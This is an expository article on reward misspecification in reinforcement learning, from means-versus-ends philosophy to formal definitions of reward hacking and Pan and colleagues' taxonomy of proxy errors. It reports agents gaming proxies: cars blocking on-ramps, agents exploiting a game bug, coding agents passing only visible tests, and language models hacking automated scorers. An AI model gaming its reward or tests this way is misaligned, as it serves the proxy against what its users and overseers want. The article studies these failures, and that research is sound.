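# Reward misspecification: how its kinds are classified, and the confusion of instrumental with terminal goals

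## Rewards, values, means and ends

Reward misspecification is a mismatch between the goal people give a learning system and the goal they have in mind. It arises in reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program (the agent) tries out actions and adjusts its behaviour to collect as much reward as it can. The reward is a number assigned by a rule called the reward function. Designers write this function by hand or fit it to data, and outside very simple settings it usually departs from what they want. Some departures don't affect the agent's eventual behaviour, but others lead to behaviour that nobody intended, and researchers have classified the errors behind these in several ways. One such error is to ignore the old philosophical distinction between means and ends and reward an agent for the means to a goal as though they were the goal itself.

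### Reward and value

Benjamin Van Roy's lecture notes *Reward Learning* (2025) use chess as an example because it is one of the few activities for which people can write down their preferences exactly. A state describes the situation at one moment, which in chess means the position of the pieces and whose turn it is. An action is a move. The next state depends on the current state and the action, usually with some uncertainty, which in chess comes from the opponent's reply. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. The choice may involve chance, so formally a policy gives each state a probability distribution over actions. The reward function r assigns 1 to every winning position, −1 to every losing position and 0 to all others (Van Roy leaves draws aside).

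To compare policies, one needs a single score for each. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, use the average reward, which is the expected reward per step over an endless run:

average reward of a policy = lim (n → ∞) E[r(S₀) + r(S₁) + … + r(Sₙ₋₁)] / n

Here Sₜ is the state at time t and E is the expected value when the agent follows the policy. Suppose an agent plays a series of games, making 40 moves in each, and wins three games in four. Its average reward is (0.75 − 0.25)/40, or 0.0125 per move. The best policy is the one with the highest average reward, written ρ.

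The value function V measures something else, namely how good it is to be in a given state once everything that is likely to follow counts too. Marklund and colleagues define it by adding up how far each reward, from the current state onwards, exceeds or falls short of ρ when the agent follows the best policy:

V(s) = lim (γ → 1) E[Σ γᵗ (r(Sₜ) − ρ)], starting from S₀ = s

The factor γ, slightly below 1, shrinks distant terms so that the infinite sum converges, and taking the limit as γ approaches 1 then removes its influence. Suppose two chess positions each have ten moves left. In one, the agent still has its queen and, with best play, wins nine times in ten. In the other, it has lost its queen and wins one time in ten. Both positions have a reward of 0, but their expected results are 0.8 and −0.8, so their values differ by 1.6.

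Early game-playing programs chose moves using rough estimates of value. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Norbert Wiener (1960) described machines that gave numerical weights to pieces gained or lost, mobility and command of the board, then chose the move with the highest total. More advanced checkers programs revised their weights according to which ones were associated with won games. Even these played the end of a game clumsily because they used the same strategy throughout, although on a nearly empty board getting into position matters more than direct attack. The worth of a piece depends on what the player can still do with it to win, and a win is worth 1 however the player reaches it.

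### Ends and means

A terminal goal is something a person wants for its own sake, an end. An instrumental goal is something a person wants because it leads to something else, a means. A chess player who cares only about winning has one terminal goal, and protects the queen only in so far as it helps to win. The value function keeps the two apart in a simple way, because it satisfies the equation

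V(s) = r(s) − ρ + E[V(next state)]

The term r(s) is the state's value in itself, and the last term is the value it has because of where it leads. A purely instrumental goal has a zero or negative r(s), so its high value comes entirely from the last term.

The distinction between means and ends goes back to Greek philosophy. Aristotle observed in *Nicomachean Ethics* that some crafts serve others, as bridle-making serves riding and riding serves military strategy, which aims at victory. He argued that if people chose everything for the sake of something further, the process would go on forever and desire would be "empty and vain". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) makes the same point by asking why it is good to help people in need. One answer is that it is good for their needs to be met, perhaps because that brings them pleasure, but eventually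 the answer has to be that something just is good.

John Dewey and Monroe Beardsley rejected this picture. Dewey held that what is an end in one context is a means in another, so any timeless list of ends is a mistake. Beardsley argued that nothing has non-derivative value. Reinforcement learning still has Aristotle's structure, because value has to come from reward. If r is zero in every state, then V is zero everywhere and no policy beats any other. But Dewey's objection raises doubt about whether any fixed r describes a real person's values for long.

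Terminal goals are obvious in chess but harder to infer from ordinary choices. Marklund and colleagues imagine Alice, whose AI assistant learns her tastes by watching what she picks, choosing vegetables over ice cream. She may simply enjoy vegetables more. Or she may choose them because she believes they are good for her health, in which case she may even dislike eating them. If she enjoys vegetables, she would like the assistant to cook them more often. If she likes ice cream but worries about her health, she would be better off if it found a healthier ice cream. Seeing her choose between vegetables and an equally healthy ice cream would help show which explanation is right, because health would no longer favour either option.

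People value many things both as means and as ends. In the passage of Plato's *Republic* that God and the Good Life's *Why Be Good?* reproduces, Glaucon lists goods that people welcome only for themselves, such as harmless pleasures, and goods that they put up with only for their results, such as medical treatment and ways of making money. He places knowing, seeing and being healthy between these, since people welcome them both for themselves and for their results. Aristotle put honour, pleasure and virtue in the same position and offered a test: people would still choose them if nothing resulted from them. The formalism can represent such goods, since a state can have a reward of its own and also lead to further reward. In practice, it is hard to work out how much of a person's attachment to health, say, belongs in r(s) and how much in the term for later reward.

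Money is a more awkward case because it can change from a means into an end. John Stuart Mill, in *Utilitarianism* (1863), remarked that money is originally no more desirable than a heap of "glittering pebbles", and that its worth lies in what it will buy. Yet through long association with those things, he thought, people come to want money for itself, and the desire to possess it often outgrows the desire to use it. Mill concluded that money had then become a part of the person's happiness and was no longer just a means to it. The philosopher G. E. Moore, in the chapter *Hedonism* of *Principia Ethica* (1903), objected that Mill "has broken down the distinction between means and ends" by conflating what people desire with what is desirable.

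Moore's complaint against Mill's theory of happiness is fair, but Mill's psychological observation does not depend on the theory, and it matters for inferring goals from behaviour. One person saves compulsively because money has become an end for her. Another saves just as hard because she fears illness in old age. A reward function that rewards a growing bank balance may describe the first saver quite well, but it misdescribes the second, who would happily spend all her savings on a guarantee of good care.

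Christine Korsgaard (1996) argues in *Two distinctions in goodness* that philosophers have often confused the distinction between final and instrumental goods with the distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic goods. A good is final if people value it as an end, and instrumental if they value it as a means. It is intrinsic if its value comes from the thing itself, and extrinsic if its value comes from its relations to other things. The pen Abraham Lincoln used to sign the Emancipation Proclamation, an example the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from Shelly Kagan, may be both final and extrinsic, since it may be valuable for its own sake but owes that value to its history.

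In *Objective and Unconditioned Value*, Rae Langton (2007) accepts most of this but argues that people value some things neither as ends nor as means. A man may treasure his wedding ring for the sake of his marriage. The ring is not an end to him, because he values it for the sake of something else, and it is not a means, because he doesn't value it for its effects. Reward researchers' terms "terminal" and "instrumental" correspond to Korsgaard's "final" and "instrumental". The source of a thing's value does not affect the mathematics as long as the description of the state includes whatever the value depends on, such as the pen's history.

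### True and proxy rewards

Outside games, nobody can write down the reward for every state. There may be infinitely many states, and, as Van Roy notes, spelling out preferences over all of them would take too much time and thought. Designers therefore use a proxy reward r̂, which the agent learns to maximise, in place of the true reward r, which scores states as the person in charge wants them scored. A reward function is misspecified when r̂ differs from r in a way that can change which behaviour counts as better. Doubling every reward, or adding the same constant to each, is harmless because it doesn't change the ranking of policies.

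Van Roy illustrates the danger with the story of King Midas. In his version, a genie grants the king's wish that everything he touches turn to gold, so his food, his water and finally his daughter do too. Midas had misstated his preferences, and the genie optimised what he had stated. Researchers call this reward hacking, meaning behaviour that scores well on the proxy reward and badly on the true one, though formal definitions vary. Misspecification is a fault in the reward function, and it need not lead an agent to hack the reward. Gold also suits the example because most of its worth, like that of Mill's money, lies in what people can get with it.

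Wiener saw the same problem in automation. He wrote that a factory programmed to maximize bottle production may bankrupt its owner with unsaleable stock before he learns that he should have stopped six months earlier. Bottles are a means to income only if people buy them. His more serious example was learning machines that might one day direct a nuclear war. Such machines could not learn from real wars, so their programmers would have to train them on war games. If the rules for victory in the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win under those rules in a way that destroyed the country.

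In his best-known sentence, Wiener warns users to make sure that "the purpose put into the machine" is what they truly want if the machine acts so fast and irrevocably that its operators cannot step in once they have started it. People quote this condition less often than the warning itself. When operators can step in, an error in the stated purpose does less harm. Van Roy makes a related point about Midas, whose story could have ended well if the genie had been unsure of the king's wish and had asked whether he really wanted his food turned to gold too.

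### Learning a reward from human choices

People who cannot write down what they want may still recognise it when they see it. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers of current AI products widely use, relies on this. The procedure has three steps.

First, people look at two partial trajectories, which are short stretches of states and actions, and say which they prefer. These might be two sequences of ten moves in chess, or two answers to the same question from a chatbot.

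The developers then fit a reward model, usually a neural network, that accounts for the choices. To do so they need an assumption about how choices depend on rewards. In the approach that Paul Christiano and colleagues popularised in 2017, each stretch gets a score equal to its partial return, the sum of the rewards inside it, and the probability that a person prefers stretch h to stretch h′ is

p(h, h′) = σ(partial return of h − partial return of h′), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

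If the two scores are equal, the formula gives each stretch a 50% chance. A lead of 1 raises the higher-scoring stretch's chance to about 73%, and a lead of 3 to about 95%. The fitting procedure adjusts the rewards to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible.

Finally, the developers train a policy to maximise the fitted reward, which serves as the proxy r̂. Van Roy judges that this often works better than writing the reward by hand, though it remains prone to reward hacking. The agent has access only to a model of people's choices, and the example of Alice's vegetables shows how little a choice can reveal about what someone wants.

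### Three questions about a misspecified reward

Researchers can ask how a proxy differs from the true reward, where the difference came from, and how it affects an optimiser's behaviour. Answering one question does not settle the others. Suppose a proxy for chess gives the usual 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and adds a bonus for every move on which the agent still has its queen. This proxy differs from the true reward by also rewarding a means of winning.

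A programmer may have added that bonus to speed up learning, since a beginner rarely wins and the bonus for keeping the queen provides feedback on every move. Or a reward model may have learned it from people who preferred the sequences in which the queen survived. The programmer can delete the bonus from the code, but correcting the reward model is harder because the error lies in how the fitting procedure infers rewards from people's choices.

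The agent's behavior depends on the size of the bonus. If the bonus is small enough, the best policy under the proxy wins as often as the best policy under the true reward, and the bonus only breaks ties between equally good moves. If it is large compared with the reward for winning, the agent will not sacrifice its queen even when doing so would force checkmate.

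## When a reward function counts as misspecified

Some differences between a proxy reward and the true reward are harmless. Doubling every reward or adding a constant to each produces an equivalent function, one that ranks all policies in the same order. Potential-based shaping, which adds rewards for changes in a score attached to states, also leaves the best policy unchanged.

Even adding a constant to the reward is harmless only in some tasks. In a task that never ends, a bonus of 1 per step doesn't change which behavior is best. But if a task ends when a robot leaves a maze, and its score is the sum of its rewards, the same bonus rewards it for staying inside. Whether two reward functions are equivalent therefore also depends on the environment and on how rewards are added up.

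Researchers disagree about which of the remaining differences matter. They compare different sets of policies and set different thresholds for a bad result, so the same reward function can count as misspecified under one definition but not another.

### Hackable rewards

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Two reward functions are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

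J(π) < J(π′) and Ĵ(π) > Ĵ(π′)

A proxy reward function is hackable if switching from one policy to another can raise the expected total reward under the proxy while lowering it under the true reward function. Later rewards count for less in both totals. If no pair of policies meets this condition, the two functions are unhackable. An unhackable proxy may still give equal scores to policies that differ under the true reward.

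One example is a household robot that earns a fixed reward for each room it cleans. The table lists the rewards for the attic, bedroom and kitchen, in that order.

| True rewards | Proxy rewards | Policies that the two rank in opposite orders |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | None |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Attic only; bedroom and kitchen |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | None |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Attic and bedroom; kitchen only |

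If the proxy rewards only cleaning the attic, then cleaning the attic earns 1 under both the proxy and the true reward function, while cleaning the other two rooms earns 0 under the proxy and 2 under the true function. If the proxy values all rooms equally, it ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom above cleaning the kitchen. That ranking is correct when the kitchen is worth 2, because the attic and bedroom are together worth 2.5, but wrong when the kitchen is worth 3. Roughly, designers can safely omit details that together matter less than any detail they keep.

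A proxy can be unhackable and still produce poor results. A robot trained on the proxy 1, 1, 0 gets no reward for cleaning the kitchen. A constant reward scores all policies equally, so it is useless even though it is unhackable whatever the true reward is.

The table also assumes that the robot either always cleans a room or never does. If it can choose at random, the proxy 1, 1, 0 becomes hackable too. A policy that cleans only the attic, 60% of the time, scores 0.6 under both functions. Another that cleans the attic half the time and the kitchen always scores 0.5 under the proxy and 1.5 under the true reward function.

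Skalse and colleagues proved that, in every environment with finitely many states and actions, two reward functions that are unhackable over the set of all stochastic policies must be equivalent unless one of them is trivial. Stochastic policies may choose actions at random, and a trivial reward function gives every policy the same score.

The proof relies on a policy's score being a weighted sum of rewards. The reward for each action in each state is weighted by the number of times the policy is expected to take that action there, with later visits again counting for less. These visit counts are the policy's coordinates in a space, and each reward function has a direction in that space in which scores rise fastest. If two reward functions have different directions, some small step raises the score under one and lowers it under the other. Such a step is always available when the policies'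 probabilities can vary continuously. Considering only nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies doesn't rule it out, since those sets also leave room for small steps.

The result changes when the set of policies is finite, because there are gaps between the policies' visit counts. Skalse and colleagues showed that for any true reward and any finite set of policies, such as all deterministic policies, there is an unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition missing from their statement, that the visit counts must not all lie on one line. With only two policies, they always do. A proxy that doesn't tie the two policies must either rank them as the true reward does or reverse that ranking, so it is either equivalent or hackable.

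Neural network policies vary continuously, so almost any proxy used to train them is hackable in this sense. Skalse and colleagues therefore recommend using a learned reward to find a policy in a safe setting, then checking that policy before deploying it. But they also call their definition "arguably too strict", because a proxy counts as hackable if it and the true reward rank even one pair of policies in opposite orders, even if training would never come near that pair. For example, a robot learning to wash dishes might in principle solve climate change and get no proxy reward for it, but nobody needs to worry about this reversal.

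The bonus for keeping the queen in chess shows how strict the definition is. There is always some policy that keeps the queen a little longer but wins slightly less often than another, so the proxy is hackable even if the bonus is too small to affect how often the best policy wins. Skalse and colleagues suggest relaxing the definition by either ignoring reversals that lose little true reward or weighting each reversal by the chance that it occurs during training.

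### Falling below a reference policy

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) look for a definition of reward hacking that fits the proxies people use. It should exclude reward functions that never had anything to do with the goal. For example, an agent that maximises the negative of the true reward does terribly, but it hasn't hacked a reasonable proxy. The definition should also say how bad a result must be to count, since a mediocre result is not necessarily a hack.

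They address both problems with a reference policy, such as ordinary human driving or a chatbot before reinforcement learning. A reward function counts as a proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward over the states and actions that the reference policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for that proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy.

One example is a traffic simulator in which a few autonomous cars influence the flow among human drivers. The true reward is the negative of total commute time, and the proxy is average speed. When cars drive as people do, higher average speeds go with shorter commutes. But autonomous cars trained to raise average speed learn to block the on-ramps, so highway traffic moves freely while the cars on the ramps wait indefinitely. Human drivers almost never stop on a ramp indefinitely, so the correlation between speed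 and commute time reflected almost no such cases.

Laidlaw and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations of pandemic lockdowns and insulin dosing, in RLHF and in a small grid world. The proxy correlated with the true reward under the reference policy, but unrestricted optimisation of the proxy lowered the true reward below that policy's level. In the insulin simulator, where the proxy prioritises cutting the cost of insulin, the true reward fell from −72,600 to −599,000. Since earlier work had presented several of these cases as reward hacking, the tests show that the definition covers familiar examples. They provide less evidence about whether it would also classify harmless behaviour as reward hacking.

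The definition leads to a guarantee. Let c be the correlation, and measure gains over the reference policy in standard deviations of each reward under that policy. Then

true gain ≥ [proxy gain − √((1 − c²)D)] / c

D, the chi-squared divergence, measures how far the optimised policy's visits to states and actions depart from the reference policy's. To calculate it, divide the optimised policy's visit frequency by the reference policy's, average this ratio over the optimised policy's visits, and subtract 1. With a correlation of 0.8, a proxy gain of 1 standard deviation and a D of 1, the true reward must rise by at least half a standard deviation. But if the optimised policy spends half its time in a situation that takes up 1% of the reference policy's time, D is about 24, and the proxy gain must reach almost 3 standard deviations before the formula guarantees any improvement in the true reward.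 If the optimised policy goes somewhere the reference policy never goes, the guarantee no longer applies.

When Laidlaw and colleagues penalised this divergence during training in the insulin simulator, the true reward rose to −47,600, close to the −43,400 they got by training directly on the true reward. The usual RLHF penalty, which compares the two policies' choices of action in each state, gave −73,400, no better than the reference policy. Lowering a dose slightly is a small change in action, but doing so repeatedly can take a patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. These figures are for the best of several penalty strengths, which a designer who cannot measure the true reward would have to guess.

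Whether behaviour counts as reward hacking also depends on the reference policy. The cleaning robot's true rewards for the attic, bedroom and kitchen are 1, 1 and 1, and its proxy rewards are 1, 1 and 0. A policy that cleans the attic and bedroom but skips the kitchen maximises the proxy and has a true score of 2. If the reference policy cleans each room half the time, it scores 1.5 on average, so the robot has improved on it. If the reference policy cleans each room 90% of the time, it scores 2.7, so the same behaviour is reward hacking. The proxy and true rewards are positively correlated in both cases.

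Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, object that doing worse than a good reference policy need not be harmful. They add that a single threshold doesn't show how far short a policy falls, since policies just below it and far below it both count as hacking. The objection matters less to a developer who already has the reference policy and is deciding whether to replace it, because a new policy's doing worse is a good reason not to switch.

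### When the user is wrong about the agent

Hackability and correlation both assume that a true reward exists and applies in the environment where the agent acts. In *Expectation Alignment*, Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024) start instead from what the user expects the agent to do. They express expectations as limits on how often the agent visits certain states, such as never entering one room and spending some time in another. The user chooses a reward function that will lead the agent to meet every expectation if the user's beliefs about the environment, the agent's abilities and how it plans are right. The function is misspecified if, in the agent's actual environment, at least one optimal policy breaks an expectation.

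Suppose the cleaning robot's owner believes that the robot must pass through the kitchen to reach the attic and that it cleans every room it enters. Rewarding only a clean attic and bedroom then seems enough to get the whole house clean. If the robot has another route, the kitchen may stay dirty and the reward function is misspecified, even though it never reverses the true ranking of deterministic policies. The owner could have listed the clean kitchen as a requirement too, but complete lists soon get very long. People also leave out what they think is impossible, such as a robot jumping onto the table.

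Mechergui and Sreedharan argue that sometimes no reward function can both look right to the user and produce the outcome the user wants in the agent's environment. In their example, a robot can press one of two switches. One leads to a safe end state and the other to an unsafe one, but the user believes the reverse. Any reward function that looks right to the user therefore sends the robot to the unsafe state. They conclude that no single "true" reward can fit both the user's beliefs and the environment, which would also rule out methods that try to recover one.

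The example depends on attaching rewards to actions. The robot takes no actions in the end states, so it can be rewarded only for pressing a switch. A reward for reaching the safe state would lead it to press the correct switch however the switches were wired, because the user is mistaken about the means, not the end. This doesn't refute the general claim, since people may have expectations that are harder to express as a reward for reaching a state. But the example does show that a reward function can fail in a new environment because it rewards steps that lead to the goal only under the designer's assumptions.

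An agent's beliefs can also be wrong. Many agents plan with a world model, a learned prediction of what their actions will lead to. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* defines model exploitation by analogy with hackability: under the same reward function, one policy does better than another in the model but worse in reality. Any such reversal could also come from an accurate model and some wrong reward function, so an observer who sees only the bad choice cannot tell whether the model or the reward function was wrong.

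Not every error in a reward function can be reproduced by an error about consequences. If the true reward favors pressing the left button and the proxy favors pressing the right one, whatever happens next, no false prediction could lead to the same mistake. The two kinds of error need different repairs, because better predictions fix a faulty world model but make an agent more effective at pursuing a faulty reward.

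Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, criticise the common assumption that a trained system satisfies the objective its developers gave it. A network may be too small to represent the best policy, its training data may not match the world, or training may stop before finding the best policy the network could represent. An agent can therefore behave badly under a perfectly specified reward, or behave well under a misspecified one because it hasn't found the behaviour that exploits the error.

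Misspecification is a relation between two reward functions and can exist before training begins, whereas reward hacking depends on the policy that training produces. Hacking requires a misspecified reward, but Skalse and colleagues stress that it may not occur even when the proxy is hackable.

### Catastrophe and the information in a proxy

A robot that knocks over a vase and an agent that destroys a city both leave people worse off than before. To tell them apart, Marklund and colleagues use two reference points. The baseline value is the expected true reward if nobody deploys the agent. The orthogonal value is the expected true reward of a sequence of states that has nothing to do with what people want. To pin it down, they take the sequence whose probability distribution has the shortest description as a computer program. For a number η between 0 and 1, performance is η-catastrophic if

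performance ≤ η × orthogonal value + (1 − η) × baseline value

In one example, a point moving on a grid, the baseline value is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0. A performance of 3.9 loses half the difference between them, so it is 0.5-catastrophic.

The computer game Minecraft, in which players build with blocks, gives a better sense of the loss. Suppose a player has spent a long time building a city. If a random process then filled every cell of the world, the city and everything else of use would be gone. This is far worse than leaving the player to carry on alone, but much better than what a malicious agent could do, such as building a city of giant spiders for a designer with a phobia of them. The orthogonal value is meant to capture destruction as a by-product of other aims, which most writers on AI risk fear more than malice.

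Marklund and colleagues first tried a different lower reference point, the result a maximally competent agent would produce while pursuing a goal unrelated to human preferences. They came to regard it as problematic because it depends on what such an agent would do, which is far from obvious. The new definition avoids this problem but has others. The shortest description depends on the programming language, and they argue only informally that the choice of language rarely matters. Performance is also averaged over the designer's uncertainty, so many good outcomes can mask a small chance of ruin.

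Whether a capable agent would cause such a loss depends partly on how much its proxy reveals about the true reward. A simple model shows why. Divide all possible outcomes at random into L groups, and suppose that only one group will turn out to be attainable. The designers must fix the proxy before anyone knows which. The agent then finds out and brings about the attainable outcome with the highest proxy reward. A fraction s of all outcomes is acceptable, and knowing whether one is acceptable gives no clue about any other. For the agent to reach an acceptable outcome with probability q, where q is greater than s, the proxy must carry at least this many bits of information about the true reward:

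L × [q log₂(q/s) + (1 − q) log₂((1 − q)/(1 − s))]

If one outcome in a thousand is acceptable and the designers would settle for even odds of getting one, the part in brackets is about 4 bits. They need that many bits for every group, because they don't know which one the agent will face. A million groups require about half a megabyte, which is no obstacle, but a trillion require about 500 gigabytes. The strength of the argument therefore depends on how many separate contingencies a proxy must cover, and nobody has a reliable estimate of that for the real world.

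The model's other conditions are also open to doubt. Human preferences are highly structured. A rule against killing people, for example, rules out an enormous number of outcomes at once. Grouping similar outcomes accounts for some of this structure, but the model still assumes that what people want in one group gives no information about what they want in another.

The model also assumes that whether people would like an outcome is unrelated to whether the agent can attain it. Marklund and colleagues give reasons to think the present world does reflect human preferences. People have shaped it to suit themselves and continue to do so, and evolution adapted them to conditions such as the level of oxygen in the air. If attainable outcomes mostly resemble the present, more of them will be acceptable than the model implies. This is less reassuring for an agent that can change the world drastically.

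The most useful condition to drop is that designers fix the proxy in advance. If the agent can ask people after it learns which outcomes are attainable, the designers need information about only one group. In the example, they then need about 4 bits instead of half a megabyte. Van Roy's cautious genie has the same advantage if Midas understands the question.

Designers can also keep the agent close to ordinary behaviour. It then cannot seek out the rare outcomes where a poor proxy is most misleading, so even a proxy with little information can bring some improvement. In the formula of Laidlaw and colleagues, a weaker correlation requires a heavier penalty on departures from the reference policy. This restriction also makes the agent miss good outcomes that lie far from current practice.

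Maier and colleagues argue for a general limit on how strongly developers optimise general-purpose AI, citing Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become unreliable once people make it a target. They argue that nobody can tell in advance how far developers can optimise a proxy before it fails, and that the damage may be irreversible. This is a good argument for caution where mistakes cannot be undone. But not knowing where the point of failure lies is no evidence that it is close, so the argument does little to help developers decide where to set the limit.

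### Choosing a definition

Testing for hackability suits someone who wants assurance before training that no change of policy can raise the proxy reward while lowering the true one. When all stochastic policies are considered, some change almost always can, so the test is more informative when the choice is among a few finished policies. A developer who has a tolerable policy and wants to know how far to optimise it will learn more from the correlation between the two rewards and the distance between the old policy and the new one. A user puzzled by what a robot has just done would naturally start with the expectation it broke and the belief behind that expectation. The baseline and orthogonal values apply to questions about large-scale damage, where merely falling short of the best policy matters little.

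Classifying errors in reward functions requires a broader standard than any of these, because it must cover every difference that can change which behaviour counts as better. By that standard, a tiny bonus for keeping the queen is the same kind of error as a large one, whether or not either causes the agent to lose games, since both reward a means of winning.

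## Wrong weights, wrong measures and wrong scope

A proxy reward can differ from the true reward in what it measures, how heavily it weights each measure, and where or when it measures. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) classifies misspecified rewards by these differences, and researchers still use its classification. In the paper's running example, a city's self-driving cars should shorten commutes and limit carbon emissions by avoiding hard acceleration.

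Misweighting means that the proxy contains the same desiderata (things the designer wants) as the true reward but gives them different relative importance. Suppose the true reward subtracts 1 for each minute of a journey and 2 for each hard acceleration, while the proxy subtracts only 0.5 for an acceleration. A calm driver takes 30 minutes and accelerates hard 4 times, while an aggressive driver takes 27 minutes and accelerates hard 8 times. The calm driver has the higher true reward (−38 against −43), but the aggressive driver has the higher proxy reward (−31 against −32).

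An ontological error uses a different measure for the same concept. The city might judge congestion by average speed when it cares about commute time. A scope error restricts the measurement to part of the relevant domain, such as a particular area or period. If monitoring every road costs too much, the city may monitor only its highways, and the cars can then improve their score by pushing congestion onto local streets.

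### Nine proxies in four simulators

Pan and colleagues tested the consequences in four simulated environments. In the first, an agent controls some of the cars in traffic. In the second, it tightens or loosens COVID restrictions in response to test results. In the third, it gives insulin to a patient with type 1 diabetes, and in the fourth, it plays Riverraid, an Atari game in which a plane flies along a river and shoots at enemies. The researchers chose a true reward for each environment, wrote nine proxies in total, and trained agents on the proxies.

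They also varied how capable the agents were, by changing the size of the neural network, the length of training, the precision of the agent's actions and the noise in its observations. In the traffic simulator, for instance, they varied how coarsely they rounded the agent's chosen acceleration, and in the COVID simulator they varied the share of the population tested for infection. With five of the nine proxies, more capable agents earned less true reward. With four of those five, the true reward dropped sharply at some threshold of capability, where the agent's behaviour changed qualitatively.

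| Environment | Type of error | Proxy | True reward fell? | Sudden shift? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Misweighting | Penalises acceleration too little | No | No |
| Traffic | Misweighting | Penalises lane changes too little | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Ontological | Uses average speed instead of commute time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Scope | Measures speed only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| COVID | Misweighting | Penalises harm to health too little | No | No |
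| COVID | Ontological | Ignores political cost | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Misweighting | Gives too little weight to smooth movement | No | No |
| Riverraid | Ontological | Adds a penalty for shooting | No | No |
| Blood glucose | Ontological | Uses health risk instead of cost | Yes | No |

The clearest shift involved a car joining a highway. Policies with small networks let the car merge, whereas those with larger networks stopped it on the ramp, because stopping it can raise the average speed of all the cars. Suppose twenty cars are travelling at 25 metres per second, and letting one more in slows them all to 20. The average speed of the 21 cars is 20 if the car merges and about 23.8 if it stops, but if it stops, its passengers never arrive.

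In the COVID simulator, policies with larger networks imposed restrictions when few signs of infection were visible. Acting early helped both health and the economy, but it was unpopular, and the proxy left out political cost.

Sudden shifts are a problem for anyone who tests a small agent before training a larger one, because the larger agent may behave badly even if the small one behaved well. In response, Pan and colleagues proposed methods to flag policies that behave differently from a trusted one.

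Their results describe fairly small networks, each trained for a single task, and later evidence on capability is mixed. *SpecBench* (2026) compares AI coding agents' scores on tests they can see with their scores on hidden tests. Almost all the models did well on the visible tests, but weaker models did much worse on the hidden ones. The gap shrank as general ability rose but never reached zero. One likely reason for the contrast with the 2022 results is that a better coding agent can satisfy both sets of tests, while the merging car cannot both join the highway and keep the average speed up. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) reports a result closer to the earlier shifts. In one environment, language models hacked visibly only above a certain size, and only when they could predict what the automated scorer would accept.

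### Comparing the types

Misweighting lowered the true reward in one case out of four, ontological errors in three out of four, and the scope error in its only case. Nine cases are too few to rank the types by severity or to conclude that wrong weights are the mildest fault. Four of the eight misweighted and ontological proxies did harm, and if type made no difference, misweighting would still have one harmful case or none about a quarter of the time by chance.

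The choice of cases is a bigger obstacle than their number. Pan and colleagues designed the proxies themselves rather than sampling them from errors that designers make in practice. Four of the nine proxies come from traffic, including the only scope error, and the blood-glucose simulator has only an ontological proxy, so readers could easily mistake differences between environments for differences between types. The classification also doesn't depend on the size of an error, so halving a penalty and dividing it by a thousand both count as misweighting.

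Some of the verdicts are also debatable. Pan and colleagues list the misweighted Riverraid proxy as harmless in their summary of results, but they also describe its true reward falling as training went on. Counting that case as harmful would make two of the four misweighting cases harmful. In a separate exercise on detecting bad policies, they labelled seven of ten policies trained on a misweighted reward in the merging simulation as problematic.

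The other Riverraid proxy shows that a seemingly bad measure can work well. It rewarded the plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game score. Larger networks steered better and survived longer, so they scored more points by passing checkpoints. But some agents found a bug that held the plane still at the start of a level while the game ran on, and they earned proxy reward for doing nothing. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes flawed rewards, which need replacing, from environments with bugs or missing constraints, which need repair. It adds that the boundary is fuzzy, because rewards and environments define a task together. Here a programmer could fix the simulator or reward progress along the river. Pan and colleagues' three types cover only errors in the reward.

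Later experiments confirm that some of these proxies can do great harm, but they don't show which type is worse. When Laidlaw and colleagues trained agents in a traffic simulator to raise average speed, the true reward fell to −57,380, compared with −2,280 for a policy that imitated human drivers. In the pandemic simulator, where the proxy left out political cost, the true reward fell from about −12 to −30, while training on the true reward raised it to about −3. Laidlaw and colleagues had tuned the training settings so that agents would fully optimise the proxy and hack it, so these experiments are suitable for testing remedies but not for estimating how often hacking occurs.

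Both of those proxies are ontological. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) describes its five test environments as covering all three types, but the traffic, pandemic and glucose proxies it lists all replace or omit a measure. None reweights the same desiderata or narrows the area measured.

Researchers have used the glucose simulator to study opposite errors. Pan and colleagues trained on health risk and put cost in the true reward. Laidlaw and colleagues did the reverse, as did Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*. Both errors are ontological, but the first gives the patient an expensive treatment and the second sacrifices the patient's health to save money, so errors with the same label can differ enormously in how much they harm people.

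### Where one type ends and another begins

A proxy reward that ignores political cost counts as an ontological error, but it could equally be described as giving political cost a weight of zero. In the version that Liu and colleagues use, the true reward gives infections and political cost a weight of 10 each, the level of restrictions 0.1, and abrupt changes in policy 0.01. The proxy is the same but omits political cost. Lowering the weight on political cost from 10 to 0.001 would be misweighting, and lowering it to 0 is apparently a different type of error, although an agent would probably behave much the same in both cases.

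The same argument removes the other boundaries, because every error of these kinds is misweighting if the reward is written as a weighted sum over a long enough list of measurements. If the list contains both commute time and average speed, replacing one with the other moves weight between them. If it contains highway congestion and side-street congestion separately, monitoring only highways gives side-street congestion a weight of zero. The cleaning robot that earns nothing for the kitchen also fits two descriptions, since its designer may have put no weight on the kitchen or measured only the other rooms.

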